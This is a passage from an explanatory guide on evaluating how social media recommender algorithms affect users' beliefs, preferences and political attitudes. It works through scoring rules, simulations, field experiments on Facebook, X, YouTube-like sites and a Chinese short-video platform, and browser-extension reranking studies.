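The penalty is the squared difference between the probability a user gives a claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower penalties are better. Suppose Ruth thought the microwave claim, which is false, was 60% likely to be true before she watched the videos and 90% likely afterwards. Her penalty rises from 0.36 to 0.81, but a true-or-false question would record no change, since she leaned toward believing the claim both times.

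The squaring makes honesty the best policy. Someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true expects this penalty if they say so:

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

If they exaggerate and say 100%, the expected penalty is 0.30. Answering 50% to every question always gives a penalty of 0.25, a useful benchmark for a group that has learned nothing.

The mix of true and false claims in a test also affects scores when people answer with probabilities. If 95% of the claims are true, a person who answers 95% for every claim has an average penalty of only about 0.05. Evaluators should therefore report the average penalty separately for true and false claims here too.

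### How a ranking can change the quality of a feed

A ranking has to change what people see before it can affect their beliefs. Simulations help researchers work out how that might happen by letting them change one part of a platform while holding everything else fixed.

Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026), in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, simulated 10,000 users on four simplified platforms. Each post had a quality between −1 and 1, meaning how informative it was, and users reshared only posts that exceeded their personal threshold for quality. The researchers compared a feed that showed the newest posts first with one that showed the most reshared posts first. The average quality of what users saw was:

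| Platform structure | Newest first | Most reshared first |
|---|---|---|
| Separate communities, like Reddit | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Friends, groups and pages, like Facebook | 0.409 | 0.481 |
| Followers, like Twitter | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| Everyone's posts can reach everyone, like TikTok | 0.382 | 0.032 |

Popularity ranking helped on the platforms modelled on Facebook and Twitter because posts spread there from person to person, and each person reshared only what met their standards. A post with many reshares had therefore met many people's standards. On the platform modelled on TikTok, every post went straight to everybody, but each feed had room for only ten. The first posts to gain reshares took those places and kept them, so only 0.2% of posts were ever seen by anyone. Average quality depended on luck, ranging from −0.243 to 0.439 across ten runs.

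The benefit on the other platforms depends on the assumption that users recognize quality and reshare accordingly. The model also leaves out personalization, which is central to the real TikTok, and keeps users' standards fixed. Because the simulated users have no beliefs, the simulation can show how poor content might come to dominate a feed but not whether it would mislead anyone.

Li and Gao studied a different mechanism. X ranks posts by a weighted sum of the actions it predicts users will take, so many predicted likes and reposts can make up for few predicted replies. This favours posts that people share without much thought. In Li and Gao's data, 33.0% of the replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking to low-credibility sources were replies, compared with 46.4% on posts with the same total engagement that linked to high-credibility sources.

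Changing the weights did little to help. Of 2,083 combinations that Li and Gao simulated, 74.3% widened the gap in exposure between the two kinds of source to the advantage of the low-credibility ones. They propose multiplying the score by a "gate" instead:

new score = old score × 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − θ)/c))

Here s is the part of the old score that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the level at which the gate is half open, and c sets how gradually it opens. X's 2023 code gives a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Suppose post C has a 5% chance of a reply, 50% of a repost and 60% of a like, while post D has chances of 8%, 20% and 30%. With no quotes, C scores 1.475 and D scores 1.43, so C ranks first. If θ is 1 and c is 0.25, C's score falls to about 0.32 because its replies contribute only 0.675, while D's falls to about 0.83, so D ranks first.

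In the simulation, a gate with θ = 1 reduced the low-credibility sources' share of exposure by 5.0%, and one with θ = 2 reduced it by 8.1%. These estimates rely on the assumptions that users behave the same way after the change and that replies are a sign of thought. The second is doubtful, given Epstein and colleagues' evidence that people on X often reply to posts that clash with their values. If many replies are quarrels, the gate could promote posts that start them. Li and Gao also measured only the credibility of sources, so their results don't show how many false beliefs the gate would prevent.

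### What happened to beliefs when feeds changed

In the best-known experiment on this question, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*) randomly assigned some consenting Facebook users to a feed without reshared posts for three months around the 2020 American election. The change cut the share of content from untrustworthy sources by nearly a third, according to R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?*, but it also removed much ordinary political news. Users' news knowledge fell by about 0.07 standard deviations, but their ratings of the accuracy of factual claims didn't change detectably.

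An evaluator would have judged the new feed better than the old one by rating sources, worse by giving users a news quiz, and no different by asking them about claims. Guess and colleagues add that knowledge clearly fell among the participants, but the size of the fall may be different among Facebook users in general.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another experiment from the same election. Researchers reduced the content 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, which had no measurable effect on belief in false claims.

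A more direct test from that period, published in July 2026, involved nearly 16,000 consenting users of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, researchers filtered the feeds of half of them to remove posts by accounts and sites that repeatedly published misinformation. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that exposure to these sources fell by about 70%. None of the ten outcomes on each platform changed measurably, including belief in false claims and the ability to tell true claims from false ones. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports the same for the heaviest consumers of such content, although the estimates for them are less precise. The researchers conclude that cuts like this are unlikely to change beliefs immediately, but the experiment does not show what years of exposure might do.

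Adding good information has had clearer effects. In March 2024, Altay and colleagues recruited Instagram and WhatsApp users in France and Germany and asked them to follow two accounts for two weeks with notifications on. The researchers randomly assigned participants either news accounts, such as France Info or the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, or accounts about subjects such as cooking, film and art. The analysis covers 3,395 people who answered surveys before and after. The second survey added questions about events from the intervening two weeks.

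The table gives the effect of following news in standardized units, which are roughly SDs of each outcome.

| Outcome | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the news quiz | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Having heard of true stories | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Having heard of false stories | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Discernment | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Belief in true stories | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
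| Belief in false stories | 0.01 | −0.04 to 0.06 |
| Feeling informed | 0.01 | −0.04 to 0.05 |

The effects are small, with one additional correct quiz answer for every eight people. But the participants followed only two new accounts among perhaps hundreds, and they were not required to read the posts. Discernment improved because people believed more true stories, while belief in false ones stayed about the same. If most claims are true, this improvement is more valuable than a drop in belief in false stories. The participants also learned without feeling better informed, the reverse of the pattern in South Korea.

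It is less clear whether people learned from the feed itself. Those who followed the accounts and turned on notifications gained 0.21 correct answers, compared with an average of 0.12, while those who followed the accounts but left notifications off showed no significant gains. People chose whether to turn notifications on, so this comparison isn't randomized, but it suggests that phone alerts may account for much of the effect. A recommender that ranked news higher without sending alerts might have a smaller effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, detected no effect on news knowledge across five altered rankings, one of which added news.

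In a controlled setting, the ranking of posts can affect how accurate people's beliefs are. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* reports a two-wave experiment with 1,500 participants that used collaborative filtering, which selects items for a person based on other people's responses. The researchers varied how the system sampled and ranked posts, then measured how accurate participants' beliefs were and how far they agreed with one another. Both outcomes differed between versions, but the results only partly supported the researchers' hypotheses. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) presents this as evidence that even small changes to a feed can make beliefs better or worse. The effect could easily be weaker on a real platform, because people also hear about the same subjects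 from friends, television and other websites.

### Why a cleaner feed may not produce more accurate beliefs

Most people see few falsehoods, partly because they see little news. According to *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms*, news makes up only 1.4% of Facebook's feed. The study of untrustworthy sources found that the average user saw relatively little from them and that exposure was highly concentrated among a few people.

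Some rough arithmetic shows how this limits an experiment. Suppose 10% of users would meet a certain false claim in their feed, and 20% of those would come to believe it as a result. Preventing 70% of these encounters would lower belief in the claim by:

10% × 20% × 70% = 1.4 percentage points

If 30% of the control group believed a false claim, a simple comparison of two groups of 8,000 people would miss a 1.4-percentage-point reduction in that belief about half the time. Yet on a platform with 100 million users, that reduction would mean 1.4 million fewer people believing the claim. Researchers can improve the odds of detecting it by asking about several claims and adjusting for participants' earlier answers, but a null result still doesn't rule out effects that matter at scale. An evaluator should report the largest effect the data can't rule out, as well as whether the result was significant.

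A change that removes false claims from a feed can also remove true news. Suppose it keeps 2 false claims and 30 true ones from reaching a member of group A, who believes 40% of the false claims they see and 80% of the true ones. On average, that person forms 0.8 fewer false beliefs and 24 fewer true ones. Removing reshared posts seems to have had a similar tradeoff.

Li and colleagues describe an experiment from 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook knew less about current events but became slightly better at telling true claims from false ones, and believed three false claims modestly less. Whether leaving made them better informed depends on which of these two outcomes an evaluator measures.

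People pass on many rumours on WhatsApp as images and videos. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes an experiment with more than 700 Brazilian WhatsApp users. In the weeks before the 2022 presidential election, some participants went without the images and videos that others sent them on the app. They recalled fewer false rumours, and also somewhat fewer true headlines. *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* reports no significant change in the accuracy of their beliefs.

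Finally, people may learn things that the test doesn't cover. In the Facebook study with twelve headlines, participants who left the site became 0.07 SD worse at judging political news, but no worse at judging news about sport and entertainment. If the researchers had tested only sport and entertainment news, they would have found no effect on knowledge.

Altay and colleagues' test was also better suited to detecting new true beliefs than new false ones. Their second survey included five true stories from the two weeks of the experiment, but they used two older false stories because they couldn't find any new ones circulating in both countries. People may have made up their minds about these older stories before the experiment began, which would make it harder to detect any effect on false beliefs.

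Even a well-made quiz covers only a small part of what people could have learned. Suppose 200 facts were in the news over two weeks, and a new ranking led each user to learn five that they would otherwise have missed. A quiz with four questions drawn at random from the 200 would show an average gain of only 0.1 correct answers. If the five were all among 20 facts that the ranking had promoted, four questions drawn at random from those 20 would show an average gain of one correct answer. But that quiz would miss any effect on what users knew about the stories that were displaced. An evaluator can include questions on stories that the new ranking promoted, demoted and left alone, then weight the answers by the number of stories of each kind.

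## Testing whether a recommender changes preferences and attitudes

Tastes and political attitudes, unlike the questions in a news quiz, have no correct answers to score against. An evaluator can only observe changes in what people choose or say, and different causes can produce the same change. Ruth may be watching more cooking videos because she has learned something or because her preferences have shifted. She may also not have changed at all, if the recommender now identifies what she always liked more accurately and offers her more of it.

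These causes reinforce one another. What Ruth watches affects what the system offers her next, which affects what she watches after that. Randomly assigning people to recommenders shows whether the recommender caused a difference between people, but identifying the kind of difference takes further steps.

| Explanations to tell apart | Design that separates them |
|---|---|
| The recommender changed people's choices, or its users already chose differently | Assign the recommender at random |
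| The user changed, or the system learned about the user | Afterwards, offer both groups the same items |
| The user learned about the options, or the user's preferences shifted | Give both groups the same information about the options before asking what they want |
| The change lasts, or it depends on the current feed | Return both groups to the same recommender and measure again weeks later |

Learning and preference shifts are the hardest pair to separate, because the evaluator can't be certain of having told people everything that matters.

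### Predicted ratings pull users' own ratings

The simplest tests take place in a laboratory, where researchers can change a prediction and keep everything else the same. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences* (2013) reports three such experiments, two of them on television programmes. Participants saw a predicted rating that the researchers had raised or lowered, watched the programme, and then rated it themselves.

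*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews these experiments and later ones. On a five-star scale, moving the predicted rating people saw by one star moved their own ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. The effect appeared for films, television, songs and jokes, and when people rated something they had just finished. In the experiment on jokes, showing the average rating from other users had a similar effect, and showing it together with the prediction had no more effect than showing either one alone.

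Careless use of the rating scale doesn't fully explain the effect. In another experiment, participants named the price they would pay for digital songs, up to 99 cents. Raising the displayed prediction by one star raised that price by almost 20%, even when participants had to listen to a sample first.

This is the anchoring effect that complicates comparisons of expected and later ratings on MovieLens. It is less clear whether the effect is a shift in preferences. People who have just watched a programme have little left to learn about it from a prediction, so learning is a weaker explanation than it is before viewing. But they may have enjoyed the programme more, or only reported enjoying it more. Adomavicius and colleagues also note that researchers have rarely checked whether the effect lasts even a day.

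Whatever its cause, anchoring distorts the ratings that platforms use to train and compare recommenders. In the 2013 experiments, ratings shifted in proportion to the change in the displayed prediction. Suppose a user would give a film 3.0 stars without seeing a prediction, but gives it 3.35 because the live recommender displays a prediction of 4.0. The team then uses this rating to test a replacement that would have predicted 2.4. The replacement appears less accurate, with an error of 0.95 stars against the live recommender's 0.65, even though its prediction is closer to the 3.0 the user would have given without seeing one.

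| | Prediction | Error against the uninfluenced rating (3.0) | Error against the recorded rating (3.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live recommender | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Replacement | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.95 |

A more accurate replacement can look worse than the live recommender if the live recommender influenced the ratings used to judge them both. A seller who inflated a product's predicted rating would also get better ratings from customers afterwards.

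Adomavicius and colleagues tested seven ways of showing a predicted rating. Graphics caused less bias than numbers, but none of the seven removed it. Lists of recommended items without predicted ratings caused no detectable bias. A team that needs ratings free of this bias can therefore hide the predictions from a random group of users and collect ratings from them.

In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) tested whether people resist a recommender that is often wrong. The study had 30 listeners and three music recommenders, which were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. Before each ten-second excerpt, the recommender announced whether the listener would like it. The listeners had already rated the songs, so the researchers knew which announcements were wrong.

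Listeners trusted the more accurate systems more, and the differences appeared within the first ten songs. On a nine-point scale, an announcement of "dislike" lowered their ratings of songs they liked by 0.78 points, and an announcement of "like" raised their ratings of songs they disliked by 0.55 points. The main analysis did not detect any effect of accuracy on the size of these changes. In a second analysis, the researchers compared each song's rating with the rating it got under the 50% system. "Dislike" lowered ratings by 0.26 points more under the 80% system than under the 20% system, but there was no detectable difference for "like". This is only weak evidence that distrust protects people from a system's influence, because there were so few listeners and the second analysis followed a null result.

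### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Laboratory tests show that recommendations immediately influence how people rate single items. Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X to test whether a recommender can change broader attitudes over seven weeks of ordinary use. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, they answered a first survey and were randomly assigned to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. In total, 4,965 people completed the second survey in August or September.

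Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore compare people who switched feeds with people who stayed, separately for the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed and the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic one.

The effects in SD were as follows. For the first four outcomes, a positive number means a more conservative position.

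| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes on policy and current events | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | 0.03 | 0.01 |

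Only the first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. For example, about 25% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

If switching on and switching off had equal and opposite effects, switching off would have moved the combined index by about −0.12. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes that value. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain why switching off did not reverse the effect of switching on.

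Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the opposing one. It didn't move in either direction, and neither did party loyalty. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that both may be too rigid to change in a few weeks. But Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) shifted affective polarization by reranking posts on X with a browser extension (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*).

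### Why switching off may not undo the effect

A feed depends partly on the accounts a user follows, so a user's past choices affect what it shows later. To study this, Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts in both the chronological and algorithmic feeds of several hundred participants. News outlets supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds but only 11% in the algorithmic ones. The algorithmic feeds had a larger share of posts from political activists (27% versus 22%) and of conservative posts (17% versus about 15%).

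Users who came across these activists through the algorithm could then choose to follow them. The researchers examined which accounts 2,387 participants followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased how much they followed conservative activists by about 0.18 standard deviations, but didn't significantly change how much they followed liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching the algorithm off didn't significantly change which kinds of account people followed.

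The new follows also changed what people would see without the algorithm. The researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm with the chronological feeds of people who had not. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher in the switchers' feeds. The two groups' feeds had shown no such difference before the experiment.

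A simplified example shows how this could make the effects unequal. Suppose a user's chronological feed contains 10 activist posts in every 100. The algorithm adds 5, and the user follows some of the activists, which adds another 5. Turning the algorithm on has raised the total from 10 to 20, but turning it off would lower it only to 15. If the user pays most attention to the accounts they chose to follow, losing the algorithm's 5 posts would matter even less.

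The attitudes may also persist. A person who has become convinced that crime is the most urgent issue may not change their mind when posts about crime stop appearing. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the asymmetry comes from this and how much from the followed accounts, because nobody in it switched the algorithm on and then off again. The evidence that the effect outlasts the algorithm comes from comparing two separate groups of people.

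Those groups differed from the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such traits, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. People who change the default feed may react differently to an algorithm.

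### Reading Meta's 2020 experiment again

During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms, according to figures from Cunningham and colleagues. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes and polarization did not change detectably.

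Every comparison in that experiment was between people who kept the algorithm and people who gave it up after using it before the study. Giving it up corresponds to switching the algorithm off on X, which also had no effect on attitudes. The result shows that a few months without the algorithm don't change people's attitudes much. The algorithm could still have had a political effect when they first started using it.

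Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving a platform has had political effects, but switching feeds has not. People who stopped using Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. In 2020, leaving appeared to reduce support for Trump, although that result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. This fits the explanation based on followed accounts, since people who leave stop seeing those accounts too. However, leaving also removes messages, groups and hours of screen time, so it is a much bigger change than removing an algorithm.

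None of this shows that Facebook's algorithm shifted attitudes. X has a different audience, owner and ranking formula, and nobody has published an equivalent test of switching on Facebook's algorithm. Such a test would need people who hadn't already used the algorithm for years, and they are hard to find.

### How much weight the X experiment can bear

The most important result depends on only 1,206 people. The effect appears to come from Republicans and Independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test reliably whether the groups differed. The participants were active users, and the effect is probably smaller among people who rarely open the app.

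Compliance is a lesser worry. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and among those who installed the browser extension, it found 89% on the right feed. The main estimates compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it, so noncompliance would normally make the effect look smaller. People assigned to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7% against 20.9%), but the researchers calculated how far selective dropout could have distorted the results and concluded that it didn't explain them.

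The conservative direction of the shift may be specific to X in the summer of 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever content engages people, and that this content happened to be conservative in this setting. He regards the results as complementary to Meta's. Celia Díaz Catalán, another expert in the same piece, points out that the effect could grow or fade over time.

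The index of attitudes also measures more than preferences. For one item, people ranked policy issues. A person may move crime up the list because they now care more about safety, which is a change in preference, or because they have read that crime is rising, which is a change in belief about the world. Answers about the investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine also depend on what people believe has happened. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm changed political opinions, but not whether the algorithm changed people's values.

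If the survey had also asked how crime had changed over the past year, the researchers could have checked whether the two groups held different beliefs about it. They could then have shown everyone the official figures and asked for the ranking again. If the groups' rankings no longer differed, that would suggest the original difference came from their beliefs. A remaining difference would be better evidence that preferences had shifted.

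### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found much less change in attitudes in a series of experiments with 8,883 participants. The researchers built a website that looked and worked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Earlier persuasion experiments usually made people watch a particular video, which shows what would happen if everyone watched it. On a real platform, people choose what to watch, and those who choose a partisan video may react to it differently from those who would have avoided it.

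In the first three studies, each participant started with one assigned video and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four options. The balanced recommender offered two from each side of the debate, while the slanted one offered three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other side. Participants gave their opinions about a week before the session and again immediately afterward.

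The slanted recommender changed what people watched. Conservatives chose a share of conservative videos that was 12 percentage points higher than under the balanced recommender, and liberals chose a share of liberal ones that was 6 points higher. This doesn't require any change in preferences. A person who picked at random would have a 75% chance of staying on the starting side at the first choice. The chance falls at later choices, because one pick from the other side tilts the next set of options toward that side:

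75%, 62.5%, 56.3%, 53.1% (average 61.7%)

With balanced options, the average would be 50%. Random picking thus produces a shift of about 12 points, as large as the one among conservatives. An evaluator with only the viewing records could mistake the effect of different options for a change in preferences.

The slanted recommender hardly changed attitudes. It had a significant effect in only two cases, both in the same study of the minimum wage. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), it made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. Affective polarization and trust in the media showed no consistent change.

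The fourth study tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become steadily more extreme. The researchers assigned 1,032 people to fixed sequences of videos that either stayed at the same level of extremity or became more extreme. Increasing extremity made no detectable difference. Whether the sequence was liberal or conservative did affect moderates' opinions, so the questions could detect a change.

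These results are evidence against the claim that a single session of slanted recommendations radicalizes large numbers of people. They are compatible with the results from X. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, the recommendations didn't adapt to their viewing history, and participants couldn't follow accounts that would keep supplying similar videos afterwards. The experiment therefore didn't test for effects that build up through longer exposure, personalization or followed accounts.

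The two sets of results may also be closer in size than they sound. The YouTube studies could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on their scale. If answers on that scale had an SD of 0.25, an effect of 0.03 would equal 0.12 SD, the same as the effect on X. Effects of the same size can be described as "limited" or "significant", so evaluators should convert effects to a common unit before deciding that two experiments disagree.

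### When the system changes its picture of the user

What users watch can also change for months without clear evidence that their tastes changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos urging viewers to go to sleep. For about a week, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, until each person had received one.

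The campaign backfired. Among the 100,000 users analysed from each group, late-night use during the campaign was 14.75% higher in the campaign group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. However, only about 18% of the campaign group had received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group, and a typical user gets about 400 videos a day.

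Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. The campaign's reminders prompted new reactions, which the system used to update its estimates of those users' preferences and recommend content that suited them better.

To test this, they split viewing into what the system offered and what users did with it:

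videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played

In the eight weeks after the campaign, for example, the campaign group played 8.8% more gaming videos than the control group. The system recommended 6.8% more gaming videos to the campaign group, and the share of these recommendations that users played was about 1.9% higher (1.068 × 1.019 ≈ 1.088). Some of the extra recommendations came from people scrolling for longer, but gaming videos also made up a 3.9% larger share of the feed.

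Across 38 categories, recommendations tended to increase most in the categories that celebrity fans already saw often, as the researchers would expect if the system had inferred an interest in celebrities. The share of recommended videos that people played rose in almost every category, but these increases didn't follow the same pattern. If an advertising effect had made people keener on celebrities, that share should have risen most in related categories.

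The evidence for this explanation is indirect because the researchers couldn't inspect how the system represented each user. They concede that the reminders may have made people more attached to the platform in general, although time spent on live streams, which the campaign didn't target, stayed the same. The explanation also doesn't fit well with the change in celebrity entertainment's own share of recommendations, which rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than the share for games.

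The increase in the share played is ambiguous too. It could mean that users had become more interested, or that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. An evaluator with access to the platform could separate these explanations by giving a random half of each group recommendations based on their profiles from before the campaign. Suppose the average daily viewing times were then:

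| | Current profile | Profile from before the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign group | 60 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Control group | 50 minutes | 49 minutes |

When the system uses the old profiles, the groups differ by 2 minutes, which reflects changes in the users. With current profiles they differ by 10 minutes, so the updated profiles account for the other 8. The evaluator would have to measure this quickly and keep the old profiles frozen, because otherwise the system would soon add the newer information back.

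The campaign may also have changed the control group's recommendations, because the platform trains its models on all users' behaviour, including the campaign group's. That would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. Keeping the campaign group to 10% of users limited the problem.

### A checklist for designing a test

- Record the starting state. Before assigning anyone, find out which recommender each person uses, how long they have used it, which accounts they follow, and what they already believe and want. Randomize separately within each starting group, and recruit enough people from the smaller one. A simple comparison needs about 1,100 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 SD. If only 24% of users start on the chronological feed, recruiting at random would take about 9,000 people to fill both arms of a test of switching on.

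- Choose the direction of the switch to match the question. A regulator who wants to know whether giving existing users a chronological feed would change their attitudes needs to test switching off. A company that wants to know what its algorithm does to newcomers needs to test switching on, preferably with people who have never used it. A null result in one direction doesn't answer the question about the other.

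- Follow people after removing the recommender. Some participants should switch on and then off, and the evaluator should survey them at the moment of removal and again several weeks later, alongside people who never switched on. For a random half of those who consent, the evaluator can also mute the accounts they began to follow during the test. If the attitudes fade only in that half, the followed accounts were sustaining them. If they persist in both halves, the people themselves have probably changed.

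## Testing an alternative ranking independently of the platform

A test like this requires control over what people see, which usually only the platform has. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, observe that platforms rarely cooperate and that, even when they do, later changes to the platform can invalidate the findings. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help, but they could compare only the two feeds that X already offered. A browser extension, a small program added to a web browser, lets researchers test rankings that no platform has built.

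### Changing the feed inside the browser

An experiment of this kind has five steps:

1. Recruit people who use the platform on a computer and consent to have their feeds altered. They install the extension and answer a first survey.
2. Leave their feeds alone for some days or weeks, to record how they normally behave.
3. From then on, whenever someone opens the feed, the extension intercepts the posts that the platform sends and forwards them to the researchers' server.
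4. A classifier or language model scores the posts, and the server reorders, removes or adds some before returning the feed. The control group's posts go through the same server and come back in their original order, so a slower feed can't explain a difference between the groups.
5. Survey both groups again, by questionnaire or with short questions placed in the feed.

The scoring has to be fast, because people won't wait long for a page to load. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi and Saveski, 2024) offers technical advice on this and free code. One solution is to have a small model pick out the political posts and send only those to a large language model. The extension also receives only a few dozen posts at a time from the platform, so researchers who want to show people something better have to collect it themselves.

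### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

Piccardi and colleagues used this method in the summer of 2024 to test whether hostile political posts affect how people feel about the opposing party. The 1,256 people who completed the study were American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. At least 5% of the posts in their feeds were about politics or social issues. The researchers left the feeds unchanged for three days and altered them for the next seven.

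A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity toward the other party, support for political violence, and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants saw.

There were two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved each hostile post down by this number of places:

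position × number of features × 10

A third-place post with five features thus dropped 150 places, more than the 94 posts the typical participant viewed in a day. In the other experiment, with 529 people, the extension inserted hostile posts that X had recommended to other participants from the same party.

Participants rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The table shows differences from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals.

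| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the opposing party, day after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth toward the opposing party, asked in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

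The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. The change in anger was no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment, and nobody measured whether the change in warmth lasted beyond the following day.

Piccardi and colleagues planned for a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 to 2.5 degrees. Judging by the confidence intervals, the chance was only a little better than even for the survey after the experiment. With so little power, the effects an experiment detects tend to be overestimated, because only the larger estimates reach significance. The two experiments agree, which makes the finding more credible. If adding and demoting hostile posts have equal and opposite effects, combining the results gives an effect of 2.3 degrees, with an interval of about 0.8 to 3.8.

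Warmth changed by about the same amount in both experiments, even though the extension demoted an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day in one and inserted only 11 in the other. This may be partly because the inserted posts came from the most hostile ones available.

It is less clear whether the change would reduce engagement on a platform. The 2024 preprint reported no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the version published in *Science* in 2025 found that people spent less time on X and liked fewer posts when they saw less hostile content. The data and code for the published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), are public, so other researchers can check the results.

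### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether promoting better content would also work. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries, and added two rankings of their own.

Several of the five draw on bridging-based ranking, which favours content that people on opposing sides both value. Thorburn and Ovadya argued for it in Nieman Lab in 2023, and X uses a similar rule in Community Notes, where users add context to misleading posts. Suppose Democrats would rate one post 5 out of 5 and Republicans would rate it 2, while both would rate another post 3. Ranking by the average score puts the first post ahead, 3.5 to 3, but ranking by the lower of the two scores puts the second ahead, 3 to 2.

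The five rankings were:

- Uprank Bridging reordered posts and comments by the average of six qualities that Google's classifiers detect in the text: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same average but subtracted points for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering and moral outrage, and for toxicity, such as insults and threats.
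- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of each feed with posts that contradict political stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
- Diverse Approval replaced posts about politics and social issues with others that a language model expected both the average Democrat and the average Republican to find valuable. This is the closest of the five to the example above.
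- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to topics the user already saw, up to 15% of the feed.

The formula for Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic shows how much the penalties matter:

score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Suppose an angry but well-argued post scores 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for divisive rhetoric and 0.4 for toxicity, and a milder post scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The angry post ranks higher on bridging alone, but subtracting the average of the other two scores as a penalty gives it 0 and the milder post 0.3.

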